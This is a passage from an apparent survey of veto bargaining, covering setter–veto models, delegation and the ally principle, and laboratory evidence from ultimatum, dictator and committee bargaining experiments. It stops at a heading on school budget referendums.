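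The square root may understate the effect of small differences. If her losses on separate issues were added together, 100 gaps of 1 would give her a total loss of 100, and the cap would take effect at 30 issues.

Bundling hurts the veto holder here because the setter can attach changes she doesn't want to one she badly needs. If the status quo were 3 away from her ideal on every issue, she would accept the setter's proposal on each one separately, and combining them in a single bill would make no difference.

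Brown gives a case in which the two sides mostly agreed. President Gerald Ford had no major objection to a bill authorizing $3.3 billion for military purposes, but he vetoed it because it required notifying Congress before closing bases. Congress soon passed a nearly identical bill with the same spending and a modified notice requirement, and Ford signed it.

Many US governors have an item veto, which lets them strike out parts of a bill. To estimate how much this helps them, Brown simulated bargaining between a governor and a legislature with randomly chosen ideal points. In the trials where the legislature got its own ideal, its average gain rose from 114 units with one issue to 301 with five, while the governor's rose only from 83 to 96. An item veto would have increased the governor's average gain over all trials by 38 percent with two issues and by 117 percent with five. These percentages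 don't describe a governor and legislature who want similar things, because their ideal points were independent. Brown acknowledges that researchers have struggled to find strong effects of real item vetoes. One possible reason is that 41 states have rules against bills that cover several subjects, and these rules also prevent bundling.

### Refusing proposals that would benefit both sides

Ali, Mihm and Siga study a responder who often can't tell what a proposal would do. In the main example of *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, the proposer privately sees eight possible policies and proposes one. A policy worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the responder, and the status quo is worth 0 to both. The values of *x* are random, with an average of 1, and 86 percent of policies benefit both sides. The responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal, and the proposer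 doesn't know whether she can.

Suppose the proposer's favourite policy is worth 3 to the proposer and −1 to the veto holder. Among policies that benefit both, the proposer's favourite is worth 1.5 to the proposer and 0.5 to the veto holder. If she always accepted proposals she couldn't evaluate, the proposer would offer the policy worth 3, because a three-quarters chance of getting 3 is worth 2.25, more than a certain 1.5. Proposers would do this so often that accepting such proposals would leave her worse off on average.

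If the veto holder rejected every proposal she couldn't evaluate, harmful proposals would never pass. The proposer would then offer only policies that benefit both, and she would do better to say yes. In equilibrium, she says yes to about 17 percent of the proposals she can't evaluate. The policy that benefits both, worth 1.5 to the proposer, then has a 38 percent chance of passing, and the harmful policy, worth 3, has a 13 percent chance, so the proposer offers the first. It offers a harmful policy only if that policy is worth at least about three times as much to it as the best one that benefits both.

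As a result, 84 percent of proposals would benefit both sides, but only 34 percent pass. Both sides would do better if the proposer had less freedom:

| How the policy is chosen | Proposer's expected payoff | Responder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The proposer commits to policies that benefit both | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| A lottery picks one of the eight | 0.90 | 1.03 |

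The lottery works because the average policy is good for the responder, so she can safely accept one drawn at random. The proposer gains 55 percent by letting the lottery pick the policy instead of choosing it.

More options make the problem worse. As their number grows, almost every proposal benefits both sides, but the share that passes falls to 25 percent, which is the probability that the responder can evaluate the proposal. In a version where the proposer searches for policies over time, doubling the rate at which it finds them, from three to six per unit of time, reduces its own payoff by 44 percent and the responder's by 35 percent. Both lose because the responder knows that a proposer who finds policies quickly can wait for one that suits only itself.

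Helping the responder understand proposals benefits both sides, up to a point. Doubling her chance of being able to evaluate a proposal, from one in four to one in two, would double both payoffs. The proposer makes the same choices, but more of its proposals pass. Once her chance reaches about two in three, she accepts everything she can't evaluate, and any further increase lowers the proposer's payoff. Ali, Mihm and Siga suggest that senators might have been less suspicious of the Treaty of Versailles, which the Senate rejected in 1919, if President Woodrow Wilson had involved them in designing it.

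The two sides in this example agree that most policies are better than the status quo, but they rank those policies in opposite orders. Suppose instead that their ideal points are close together, with the status quo at 0, the veto holder at 50 and the setter at 60. The more options this setter has, the more likely it is to find one close to 60, which the veto holder would much prefer to the status quo. More options therefore make the setter's proposals safer to accept unread. When Ali, Mihm and Siga apply their model to the 1978 setting, they assume that the setter's ideal point is more than twice as far from the status quo as the veto holder's, so the setter's favourite policies are worse for the veto holder than the status quo.

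### Choosing an ally to write the proposals

A veto holder who can choose her drafter has good reason to choose someone who shares her aims, especially if the drafter knows more than she does. Theorists call this the *ally principle*. Another version is that an agent whose preferences are closer to hers should get more freedom.

Suppose the right decision is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the drafter knows where. The veto holder wants the right decision, and the drafter always wants 0.1 more. If the veto holder decides alone, she picks 0.5, and her average squared error is 0.083. If she lets the drafter decide, every decision is 0.1 too high, and the squared error is 0.01.

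The principal can be worse off if she keeps a veto over this agent. Suppose a veto results in a default of 0.5 and the right decision is 0.55. The agent would like to propose 0.65. But if its proposals always revealed what it knew, she would work out that the right decision was 0.55 and veto 0.65, because 0.5 is closer. The agent therefore has a reason to make its proposals less informative, and she loses some of the benefit of its knowledge. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) finds that keeping a veto typically hurts the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Mylovanov's *Veto-Based Delegation* (2004) restates the condition for this example. If the agent wants *b* more than the principal does and the default is *p*₀, giving up the veto is better whenever *b* is at most (1 − *p*₀)/3. When *b* is 0.1, this holds for every default up to 0.7.

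Mylovanov also shows that the veto can be worth keeping if the principal chooses the default well. The best default here is 1 − *b*, or 0.9. In one equilibrium, the agent then proposes what it wants, but never more than 0.9, and the principal approves every proposal. Her squared error falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087, or 13 percent. If the agent's preferences are closer to hers, at *b* = 0.05, the best default is more extreme, at 0.95, and the veto reduces her error by only 7 percent.

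These models leave out the possibility that the agent makes a low-quality proposal. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto can be better than full delegation, no matter how close the two players' preferences are, if it leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals.

The ally principle is less dependable as a claim about freedom. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) supports that claim in a model with two projects, where the principal should set a lower cutoff as the two sides' payoffs become more correlated. But in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), the principal leaves the agent no discretion if their preferences are close enough.

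The principle reverses, as noted earlier, in the menus that Kartik and colleagues study. With the status quo at 0, the setter at 1 and quadratic losses, their condition for the best menu gives:

| How likely each ideal point between 0 and 1 is | Setter's best menu | What a veto holder at 0.3 gets |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 0 to 1 | 0.3 |
| In proportion to *v* | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| In proportion to *v*² | 0.73 to 1 | 0, by a veto |

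The setter offers a smaller menu when there is more reason to expect agreement. The veto holder at 0.3 has the same preferences in every row, but she does worse because the setter takes her for an ally. A veto holder at 0.9 gets 0.9 from all three menus. The result depends on how the likelihood shifts, and Kartik and colleagues note that for some other shifts towards the setter's ideal point, the setter offers more choice.

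### A setter whose aims are uncertain or may change

A veto can be valuable as insurance even if it changes nothing while the setter is an ally. Suppose again that the veto holder's ideal point is 50 and the status quo is 20. There is a 90 percent chance that the setter's ideal point is 55 and a 10 percent chance that it is 150. Without a veto, the expected distance between the outcome and the veto holder's ideal point is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 14.5. With a veto, the distance can't exceed 30, so the expected distance is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or 7.5, about half as much.

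A principal who doesn't know which circumstances are likely might prefer a rule that limits her regret in the worst case. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) derives such a rule. The agent has to clear a hurdle before departing from a default and has limited discretion beyond it, and the principal sets both the hurdle and the limit at random.

The setter's aims may also change over time. Suppose it starts at 50, in full agreement with the veto holder, and moves up by 5 each year. If the law keeps the fallback at 20 every year, as it might for a budget, her loss grows by 5 a year until it levels off at 30 after six years. If each agreement instead becomes the next status quo, the first one sets policy at 50, and she can avoid any loss by refusing every later change. But a setter who expects its aims to change has a reason to delay that first agreement, because it can get more from her later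 if the fallback is still 20.

The veto protects its holder only if she can recognise a proposal that is worse than the status quo. In the example with setters at 55 and 150, suppose she can evaluate only one proposal in four and accepts the rest on trust, which is reasonable because the setter is probably an ally. The setter at 150 then proposes 150 and usually gets it, so her expected distance is 12.75, not much better than with no veto. If she could evaluate more than about 54 percent of proposals, the setter at 150 would do better to propose 80, which she accepts whether or not she evaluates it. Her expected distance would then fall to 7.5, the same as if she evaluated every proposal.

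## Laboratory experiments with two players: the ultimatum game

A veto holder in the basic model accepts any proposal she knows is better for her than the status quo. In laboratory experiments, many people reject some of these proposals. The standard test is the ultimatum game, where the theory predicts the responder will accept the smallest possible offer.

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first of these experiments. Each proposer had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide with a responder. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 percent, and seven of the 21 proposers offered half. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, and only two proposers offered half. But responders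 refused five of the 21 offers, so experience had not taught them to accept whatever they were offered.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pools 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the money and responders refused 16.2 percent of the offers. If the players are dividing 100 dollars, these averages imply about 50 dollars for the proposer and 34 for the responder, with the other 16 lost to refusals. The proposer's true figure is slightly lower because responders mostly refuse low offers, which would have left the proposer the most. Proposers therefore have an advantage of roughly 3 to 2, rather than 99 to 1.

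Proposers who offer 40 percent may be trying to earn as much as they can rather than being generous. In industrial societies, responders refuse offers below 20 percent about half the time. A proposer who offers $15 out of $100 can therefore expect to earn half of $85, or $42.50, while one who offers an equal split that everyone accepts earns $50. Someone who wants only money should offer a good deal more than $15. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) that university students' offers are generally close to the ones that would earn them the most. These proposers work out what responders will accept, much as the theory says they should, but the theory's assumption about what responders will accept is wrong.

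Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the refusal rate for a given offer is about 13 percentage points higher when responders must state in advance the lowest offer they would take. Economics students behaved no differently from other people. Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because most studies use one city per country. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the opposite.

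### Fifteen small-scale societies

Most players in these experiments had been university students. Henrich and colleagues took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and let the players divide the equivalent of one or two days' wages. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. A selection of the results shows how little the refusals had to do with the size of the average offer:

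| Society | Country | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camps) | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Ache | Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The prediction failed in every society, sometimes because of the proposers and sometimes because of the responders. Tsimane responders accepted every offer, as the theory predicts, although nearly half the offers were 30 percent or less. But Tsimane proposers could have kept much more than they did. Hadza proposers made offers close to the one that would earn them the most, but Hadza responders often refused substantial sums.

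Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people gain from working together outside the family and by how much they buy and sell in markets. Offers tended to be higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and together the two measures accounted for 68 percent of the variation between the groups' averages. A player's age, sex and relative wealth explained almost nothing. The 68 percent figure is suggestive at best, because it comes from a small number of groups and from rankings the researchers drew up themselves. They also cite ethnographic evidence. The Hadza, whose hunters share meat reluctantly for fear of gossip and exclusion, made low offers. Among the Ache, whose hunters leave their catch at the edge of the camp for others to find and share, nearly all offered more than 40 percent.

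Other field experiments have found equally large differences among responders. Almost half of the Kenyan farmers described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* refused an offer of 30 percent. In two Fijian villages, Henrich and Henrich found that most people accepted an offer of zero, whereas every American student in their comparison group refused it. Both responses are compatible with the theory, since someone who cares only about money is indifferent between accepting zero and refusing it.

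### Why people refuse

One explanation is that people dislike ending up with less than others. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, turned this into a model. Suppose a responder is offered *s* dollars out of 100, which leaves the proposer with 100 − *s*. If *s* is below 50, accepting is worth

*s* − *α*(100 − 2*s*),

where 100 − 2*s* is the gap between the two players and *α* measures how much the responder minds being behind. Refusing is worth 0, because both players then have nothing and there is no gap. The responder therefore accepts only if *s* is at least 100*α*/(1 + 2*α*). A responder with an *α* of 0 accepts anything. One with an *α* of 0.5 requires 25 dollars, one with an *α* of 1 requires about 33, and one with an *α* of 4 requires about 44. The threshold never reaches 50, however large *α* is.

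A second parameter, *β*, measures how much a player minds being ahead. Giving away one dollar narrows the gap by two, so a proposer whose *β* is above 0.5 offers an equal split even if the responder would take less. Other proposers make the offer that serves them best, given how *α* varies among responders. Some of their offers are rejected because they don't know the *α* of the responder they face, just as the setter in the earlier examples sometimes fails because he doesn't know the veto holder's ideal point.

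The model cannot explain why the Au and the Gnau also refused offers of more than half. In these societies, accepting a gift creates a debt that the giver can call in later, and a large gift makes the receiver subordinate. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players treated very generous offers as gifts of this kind.

Responders may also refuse offers to punish the proposer for being greedy. Offers picked at random by a computer help separate this motive from a dislike of inequality, because no one chose them. In 1995, Sally Blount told some responders that a random device had picked the division. They were willing to accept less than responders who believed that the other player had picked it and would profit from it. If responders minded only the inequality, they would have set the same minimum in both cases, so at least part of the refusal is a response to the proposer's choice. A few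 responders also turned down very uneven offers from the random device, so inequality still matters to some people.

Refusals could also be mistakes. A player who doesn't understand that the game happens only once might refuse in the hope of a better offer. Researchers report that people interviewed after refusing typically don't call it an error and say they had aims other than money. *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition* (Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr, 2008) provides stronger evidence by comparing experimental results with a standard model of mistakes, in which people choose the better option more often the more it is worth to them. In this model, a player who cares only about money refuses an offer of zero half the time, because accepting and refusing are equally good. Any positive offer makes refusing a worse choice, so the refusal rate should be below half. In the experiment,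 responders who faced a single proposer refused every offer below 10 out of 100.

### Why proposers offer as much as they do

Proposers may offer 40 percent because they want to be fair or because they fear a refusal. The dictator game removes the fear, since one player divides the money and the other must accept the division. Among university students, the most common gift is zero and the second most common is half. Some students evidently like an equal split for its own sake, but many who would offer a large share in the ultimatum game give nothing in the dictator game.

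Results differ in other societies. Tsimane dictators gave 32 percent on average, not much less than the 37 percent that Tsimane proposers offered in the ultimatum game. The small difference makes sense because no Tsimane responder rejected an offer, so proposers had little to fear. Dictators among the Orma, herders in Kenya, most often gave half.

Experimenters can also hide the size of the sum from the responder. Suppose it is either 10 or 20 dollars, and only the proposer knows which. A proposer with 20 dollars can offer 5 and hope the responder thinks it is half of 10. A proposer who valued an equal division for its own sake would still offer 10. Rachel Croson found in a 1996 experiment that proposers offered less to responders who didn't know the size of the sum, so some proposers wanted only to look fair.

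Outside the laboratory, veto holders are often like the uninformed responder. A resident of Goshen can estimate how the school budget will change their own tax bill, but can't measure how much the board gains from it. If refusals depend on seeing that the other side is taking an unfair share, they should be rarer when responders can't see that share. But voters who can't see the board's share may suspect that it is unfair.

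### Higher stakes

Half of the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled came from games in which players divided 10 dollars or less. Turning down 20 percent of 10 dollars costs 2 dollars, which many people might gladly pay to punish someone. The stakes in most treaties and budgets are far higher.

In the pooled results, larger sums went with slightly lower offers and fewer refusals. The offered share fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest sum, a tiny fraction of a percent of a country's annual income per person, and the largest, 17.6 percent of it. Responders reacted much more to their share than to the sum being divided. A 48 percent increase from the average sum reduced refusals only as much as a one percentage point increase in the offer. With 37 dollars to divide and an offer of 40 percent, the larger sum would give the responder about 7 dollars more, while the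 extra percentage point would add only 37 cents.

Lisa Cameron raised the stakes further in Indonesia, to as much as three times the average participant's monthly spending. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, she reports that responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers hardly changed their offers. This created a difficulty for later researchers, because if proposers still offer 40 percent when the stakes are high, there are too few low offers to tell whether responders would still refuse them.

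Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, solved this by designing a game that nudged proposers towards low offers. They ran it in Indian villages and varied the sum by a factor of 1,000. Their results at the two highest stakes appear in *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment:

| Sum to be divided | Offers refused |
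|---|---|
| About a month's income | More than a quarter |
| About a year's income | 1 of 24 |

As the stakes rose, responders refused less often even though proposers offered them a smaller share. Andersen and colleagues conclude that refusal rates approach zero as the stakes grow. Only 24 games were played at the highest stakes, so the true refusal rate there could still be as high as about 20 percent, but the decline in refusals is clear. Refusing a tenth of the stake means giving up less than an hour's pay when the stake is a day's wages, but five weeks' pay when it is a year's income.

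The Indian results are a problem for Fehr and Schmidt's formula as well as for the theory that people care only about money. Multiplying every amount in the formula by 1,000 leaves the responder's threshold at the same percentage of the total, so a responder who refuses 20 percent of 10 dollars should also refuse 20 percent of 10,000 dollars. The results suggest instead that the wish to punish or to avoid inequality grows more slowly than the amount of money. The money-only theory's prediction may be nearly right when a single person decides about a very large sum, but the sum has to be very large, since some villagers refused offers worth part of a month's income.

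Refusals may still be common in some large decisions, because they depend on how much the person who refuses expects to lose by it. A voter in a referendum may stand to lose a lot if the proposal fails, but one vote almost never decides the result, so a voter who votes no in anger expects to lose almost nothing by it. A large electorate may therefore behave more like students playing for 10 dollars than like a villager playing for a year's income. Similarly, a delegate who refuses a bad offer on behalf of others may personally lose little. The Indian result applies most directly to a veto holder who decides alone and bears the loss from refusing.

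### Adding a competitor

In theory, a responder who can choose between two proposers gets almost everything. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared the ultimatum game with a market in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, who had to take the highest. In the market, offers in all four cities converged to the theoretical prediction, which gives the responder virtually the whole sum. In the ultimatum game, results differed from the prediction in every city, and offers were highest in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana and lowest in Jerusalem.

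The same sort of people therefore behaved as the theory predicts in the market game but not in the ultimatum game. In the market, a proposer who would like an equal split cannot get one, because another proposer will offer more. Refusing to bid leaves a proposer with nothing and doesn't make the result fairer. Fehr and Schmidt designed their model partly to explain how the same preferences could lead to even divisions between two people and very uneven ones in a market.

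Because nine proposers create a lot of competition, Fischbacher and colleagues added fewer competitors. In their experiment, 238 students in Zurich played 20 rounds, with opponents drawn at random each round. The players divided 100 points, and at most one responder could make a deal. If several responders accepted the same offer, a lottery determined who received it.

| Players | Responder's share if everyone cares only about money | Average accepted offer, all rounds | Average accepted offer, last round |
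|---|---|---|---|
| 1 proposer, 1 responder | At most 1 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| 2 proposers, 1 responder | At least 98 | 70.3 | 77.8 |
| 1 proposer, 2 responders | At most 1 | 25.5 | 18.8 |
| 1 proposer, 5 responders | At most 1 | 16.2 | 13.8 |

A second proposer raised the responder's share by more than half, but it stayed well short of 98 points. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute the shortfall to mistakes. In theory, a proposer bids 98 because the rival is certain to bid about as much. But if the rival often mistakenly bids 70, a bid slightly above 70 has a good chance of winning, and even a one-in-four chance of keeping about 30 points is worth more than a certain 2. In the experiment, the bids that earned proposers the most were between 65 and 70.

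This also suggests that the number of proposers matters more in practice than in theory, where two are enough. If each rival has a 20 percent chance of bidding 90 or more, the chance of facing at least one such bid is 20 percent for a proposer with one rival and 83 percent for a proposer with eight. That would fit the difference between the results with two proposers in Zurich and nine in the four cities, though the rules of the two games were not identical.

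Competition between responders is a harder test for the theory that people care only about money. According to that theory, a lone responder gets next to nothing, so adding a second can't make any difference. By the last round of the experiment, however, the second responder had cut the accepted offer by more than half. Fehr and Schmidt's model did much better. Fischbacher and colleagues used the values of *α* and *β* that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen to fit earlier ultimatum games, and predicted an average accepted offer of 43.4 with one responder and 17.0 with two. These predictions closely matched the results, even though Fischbacher and colleagues hadn't adjusted the values to fit them.

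Part of the drop is arithmetic. If half of all responders refuse anything below 30, a low offer to one responder fails half the time. With two responders, both have to refuse, which happens a quarter of the time, and with five, about 3 percent of the time. But each responder was also less likely to refuse a given offer when there were competitors, because a responder who expects somebody else to accept can neither punish the proposer nor prevent the inequality by refusing. The model of mistakes predicts instead that mistaken refusals should become more common with competitors, because a responder loses less by refusing if somebody else will probably get the deal anyway.

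A responder with a competitor no longer has a veto, because the proposer can make a deal without her. If people cared only about money, the veto would be worth at most one point to her. In Zurich, the accepted offer in the last round was 41 points with the veto and 19 without it. The responder thus gained a good deal from the veto, because proposers knew that she might use it at her own expense. The sums were small, however. A hundred points in the two-player game were worth 2.40 Swiss francs, or about two dollars, so refusing an offer of 20 points cost a responder less than 40 cents.

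## Laboratory experiments with committees

In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the proposer gets more than half the money under majority rule because the proposer can replace anyone who asks for too much. In laboratory committees, proposers get more than anyone else but much less than the model predicts.

Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analysed the data from every majority-rule experiment on the model through 2018. Much of what they found fits the theory. Proposers most often formed a minimal winning coalition, the smallest group that can pass a proposal, and asked for more than they offered their partners. Most committees agreed without delay. Results moved closer to the theory as players gained experience and when they could talk to each other.

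But after a failed vote, members retaliated against the proposer and the proposer's supporters. The model's formula assumes no retaliation, but a proposer who expects it has a reason to ask for less.

### Five members and 25 dollars

Frechette and colleagues compared the closed and open rules by having groups of five students divide $25. A die roll picked the proposer, and under the open rule a second roll picked the member who could amend the proposal. The money shrank by a fifth after each failed round. Most groups played 15 times.

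| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Largest share for another member | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| First proposals that passed | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

The observed shares are averages over accepted offers. The right to amend reduced the proposer's share by a quarter, almost exactly the proportion the model predicts, although the share without amendments was much lower than predicted. It also protected members whom a proposer might have left out. In the last five games, 65 percent of closed-rule proposals gave two members next to nothing, compared with 4 percent of open-rule proposals.

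Voters' behavior accounts for part of the gap between $17 and $8.30. Under both rules, voters refused every share below $4 and accepted nearly every share of $5 or more. According to the model, refusing is worth $4 under the closed rule and $6 under the open rule, so voters asked for too much under the closed rule and too little under the open rule. Frechette and colleagues think voters treated an equal fifth of the money as the least they should accept. Voters cared much less about whether other members got anything.

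A later experiment by Frechette and Vespa suggests that voters respond to what they would get by rejecting a proposal. They varied the cost of delay, and about 90 percent of votes matched the model's predictions, according to Agranov's survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020).

Proposers account for the rest of the gap. Given how people voted, a closed-rule proposer who kept $15 and offered two members $5 each would have earned $13.38 on average, but almost nobody tried it. To see whether more experience would help, Frechette and colleagues ran further sessions of 25 games. To each group they added an economics graduate student, who followed a program and asked for a little more than the highest demand that had passed so far. By the last three games, proposers were asking for $12.05 on average. The student proposed the $15 split three times, and it passed each time. Three proposals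 at or near the theoretical split, in which the proposer keeps $17, all failed; they gave each partner $4 or $4.50.

Talking helps proposers under majority rule because the other members compete for a place in the coalition. In a 2014 experiment by Agranov and Tergiman, members privately told the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer chose those who asked for the least. When the researchers required unanimity, the proposer could not replace a member who wanted more with one who would accept less. Under this rule, members talked mostly in public and about fairness, and communication made the divisions more equal. Agranov's survey attributes the difference to these two uses of communication.

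### One, two or three rounds

Agranov and colleagues tested whether proposers do worse when it is harder to work out who is in a weak position. They recruited students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine (UCI), where average maths scores are lower. Committees of three divided a prize by majority rule in games of at most one, two or three rounds. In each session, players repeated the same game 15 or 20 times in new groups. The researchers analysed only the second half, when players had some experience.

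- **One round:** If the proposal fails, the proposer and one other member each get 5 percent of the prize, and the third member gets 90 percent. The proposer should buy the vote of the member with 5 percent and keep 95.
- **Two rounds:** Everyone knows who will propose second. If both proposals fail, the two proposers get 5 percent each and the third member gets 90. Like Carol in the earlier example, the third member is the weak partner in the first round despite the large default payment, and the first proposer should keep everything.
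- **Three rounds:** If all the proposals fail, nobody gets anything. Members learn who will propose next before they vote. The weak partner is whoever will not propose next, and the first proposer should again keep everything.

The predicted share hardly changes, but working it out takes more steps as the game gets longer. The actual share fell:

| University | Rounds | First proposer's share of accepted first offers | Offers that split equally among those included | Average share the proposer tried to keep with a weak partner | Share that would have earned the proposer most |
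|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1 | 70% | 15% | 77% | 76% |
| Caltech | 2 | 60% | 25% | 69% | 69% |
| Caltech | 3 | 50% | 60% | just over 50% | 53% |
| UCI | 1 | 61% | 14% | 70% | 73% |
| UCI | 2 | 50% | 51% | 56% | 59% |
| UCI | 3 | 43% | 83% | 52% | 51% |

The fifth column covers only minimal winning coalitions, in which the proposer includes one partner and leaves the third member out. In Caltech's one-round games, 9 percent of such offers to weak partners were equal splits. In the three-round games, 62 percent were. (The three-round figures in the last three columns are for games in which somebody else would propose next.)

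Proposers also had more trouble identifying the weak partner in two-round games. In one-round games, almost all offers to a single partner went to the weak member. In two-round games, 12 percent of these offers at Caltech and nearly two-thirds at UCI went to the wrong member, whose 5 percent default payment made them look weak.

In one-round games, voters in a strong position were much more likely to refuse a given share than voters in a weak position, and the inequality of an offer had no detectable effect on votes. In three-round games, UCI voters in strong and weak positions behaved alike, and voters at both universities were less likely to accept an unequal offer.

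Agranov and colleagues conclude that people judge an offer by its fairness when they can't tell how strong their position is. If players simply disliked inequality, they should have disliked it in the one-round games too. Proposers who offered equal splits were not necessarily being generous, because the last column shows that a proposer who cared only about money would also have done best to keep about half in a three-round game.

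A proposer who doesn't know how others will vote has a similar reason to offer half. Suppose the least a partner will accept is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. The chance that an offer of *x* passes is then proportional to *x*. A proposer who expects a share *d* after a refusal gains 1 − *x* − *d* if the offer passes. The best offer maximises *x*(1 − *x* − *d*), which gives *x* = (1 − *d*)/2. A proposer who expects nothing after a refusal therefore offers half, and one who expects 20 percent offers 40 percent.

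Complexity doesn't explain the whole gap from the theory. Even in the one-round game, the most profitable demand at Caltech was 76 percent rather than the predicted 95, because weak partners refused small shares that were still better than their default payment. In the three-round game, unlike the others, all three default payments are equal, which might make an equal split seem natural regardless of the number of rounds. The one-round and two-round games offer a cleaner comparison because both use default payments of 5, 5 and 90 percent. Equal splits rose from 14 to 51 percent of offers between these two games at UCI, but only from 15 to 25 percent at Caltech.

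Knowing who would propose next also mattered less than the theory predicts. In UCI's three-round games, the first proposer is predicted to get 67 percent if nobody knows who will propose next and 100 percent if everybody does. The actual shares were 41 and 43 percent.

### Committees with a veto holder

In most experiments on vetoes in committees, the veto holder can also propose. An exception is a 1998 experiment by Güth and van Damme, which Agranov and colleagues describe. One player proposed a division among three people, a second could veto it, and the third had no say. The proposer made offers mainly to the veto holder, and the third player received very little. A veto was therefore worth something even without the power to propose, as it is in the ultimatum game.

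Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, compared committees that had a veto holder, who could also propose, with committees that had none. According to Sung's dissertation, *Essays on veto bargaining games*, the committees had three members, and the money shrank by 5 or 50 percent after a failed proposal. If all three members are equally likely to propose, the equations given earlier for a veto holder with a turn to propose predict that the veto holder's share will average 84 percent when the money shrinks by 5 percent and 43 percent when it shrinks by 50 percent.

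According to Agranov's survey, veto holders who proposed got significantly more than other proposers, including those in committees without a veto, but less than the theory predicts. Committees with a veto holder also took longer to agree, especially when delay cost them little, mainly because proposals by the other members failed. Kagel and colleagues found that members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto holders.

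An extra treatment separated the veto from the right to propose, and the veto mattered more. This can happen in the model too. When delay reduces payoffs by 5 percent, a proposer without a veto should keep only 20 percent and give the veto holder 80 percent. But the veto holder can demand that much only because they may propose later.

Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied committees that meet repeatedly, where each decision becomes the next status quo. In each round, three students, one of whom held a veto, divided 60 units worth $2. The computer picked one of the three at random to propose, so the veto holder had a one-in-three chance of proposing. A proposal needed the votes of the veto holder and one other member. If it failed, the previous division applied again. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 75 percent in some sessions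 and 50 percent in others.

A veto holder in this game can build up a large share by changing partners. Suppose each member has 20 units. The veto holder proposes 25 for themselves, 35 for one partner and nothing for the third member. If that passes, the third member has nothing, so in the next round the veto holder can offer them 5 units, take all 35 from the former partner and end up with 55. A partner who looks ahead will ask for more in the first round to make up for this risk.

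As the theory predicts, the veto holder's share tended to rise over time, and it rose more slowly when the game was more likely to continue. Once the veto holder had two-thirds of the money or more, they still had that much after the next division at least 97 percent of the time. Equal or nearly equal divisions lasted longer than predicted. They survived a round 80 percent of the time when the chance of continuing was 75 percent, and 55 percent of the time when it was 50 percent. According to Agranov's survey, a single member almost never took nearly everything in similar committees without a veto holder.

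The proposals that passed show how much the veto holder gained from proposing:

| Who made the proposal | Veto holder's average gain, 75% chance of continuing | Veto holder's average gain, 50% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The veto holder | 7.7 units | 12.8 units |
| Another member | 3.9 units | 6.8 units |

Veto holders gained about half as much from other members' proposals as from their own. In theory, they should gain nothing from these proposals, because a proposer needs to offer them only what they already have. But the other members knew that the veto holder might propose next, so these figures don't measure the value of a veto without the power to propose. Nunnari proves that, under certain conditions on how players behave, a veto holder who can never propose keeps exactly their initial share. The experiment did not test this.

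### From the laboratory to a legislature

The gap between theory and experiment might be much wider in a large legislature. In the closed-rule experiment with five members, the model predicts that the proposer gets about four times as much as a partner, but the actual ratio was about 1.25. In a committee of 101 patient members, the predicted ratio is 51. Experiments with three to seven people can't show whether members would accept such an unequal split, but *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2015) found that first proposals fail more often in larger groups.

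Most of these experiments also involve dividing a known sum of money, so whatever one member gains, another loses. They can't show how often a real proposer and veto holder want similar things, or what happens when voters don't know how much a proposal is worth to them.

The games are also short. Nunnari's longest lasted 13 rounds, and players then joined new groups. Members of a legislature may deal with each other for years, which gives them more time to reward and punish each other. In a 2020 experiment by Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, a proposer could stay in the role as long as a majority agreed. The model predicts frequent turnover, but Agranov reports in a survey that proposers kept the role for long stretches by sharing the money with the same partners.

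Coalition governments also divide ministerial posts more evenly than the Baron–Ferejohn model implies. Frechette and colleagues see a parallel with their results, but note that repeated dealings between parties, or limits on which parties can govern together, could have the same effect.

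## School budget referendums in Oregon and other US states

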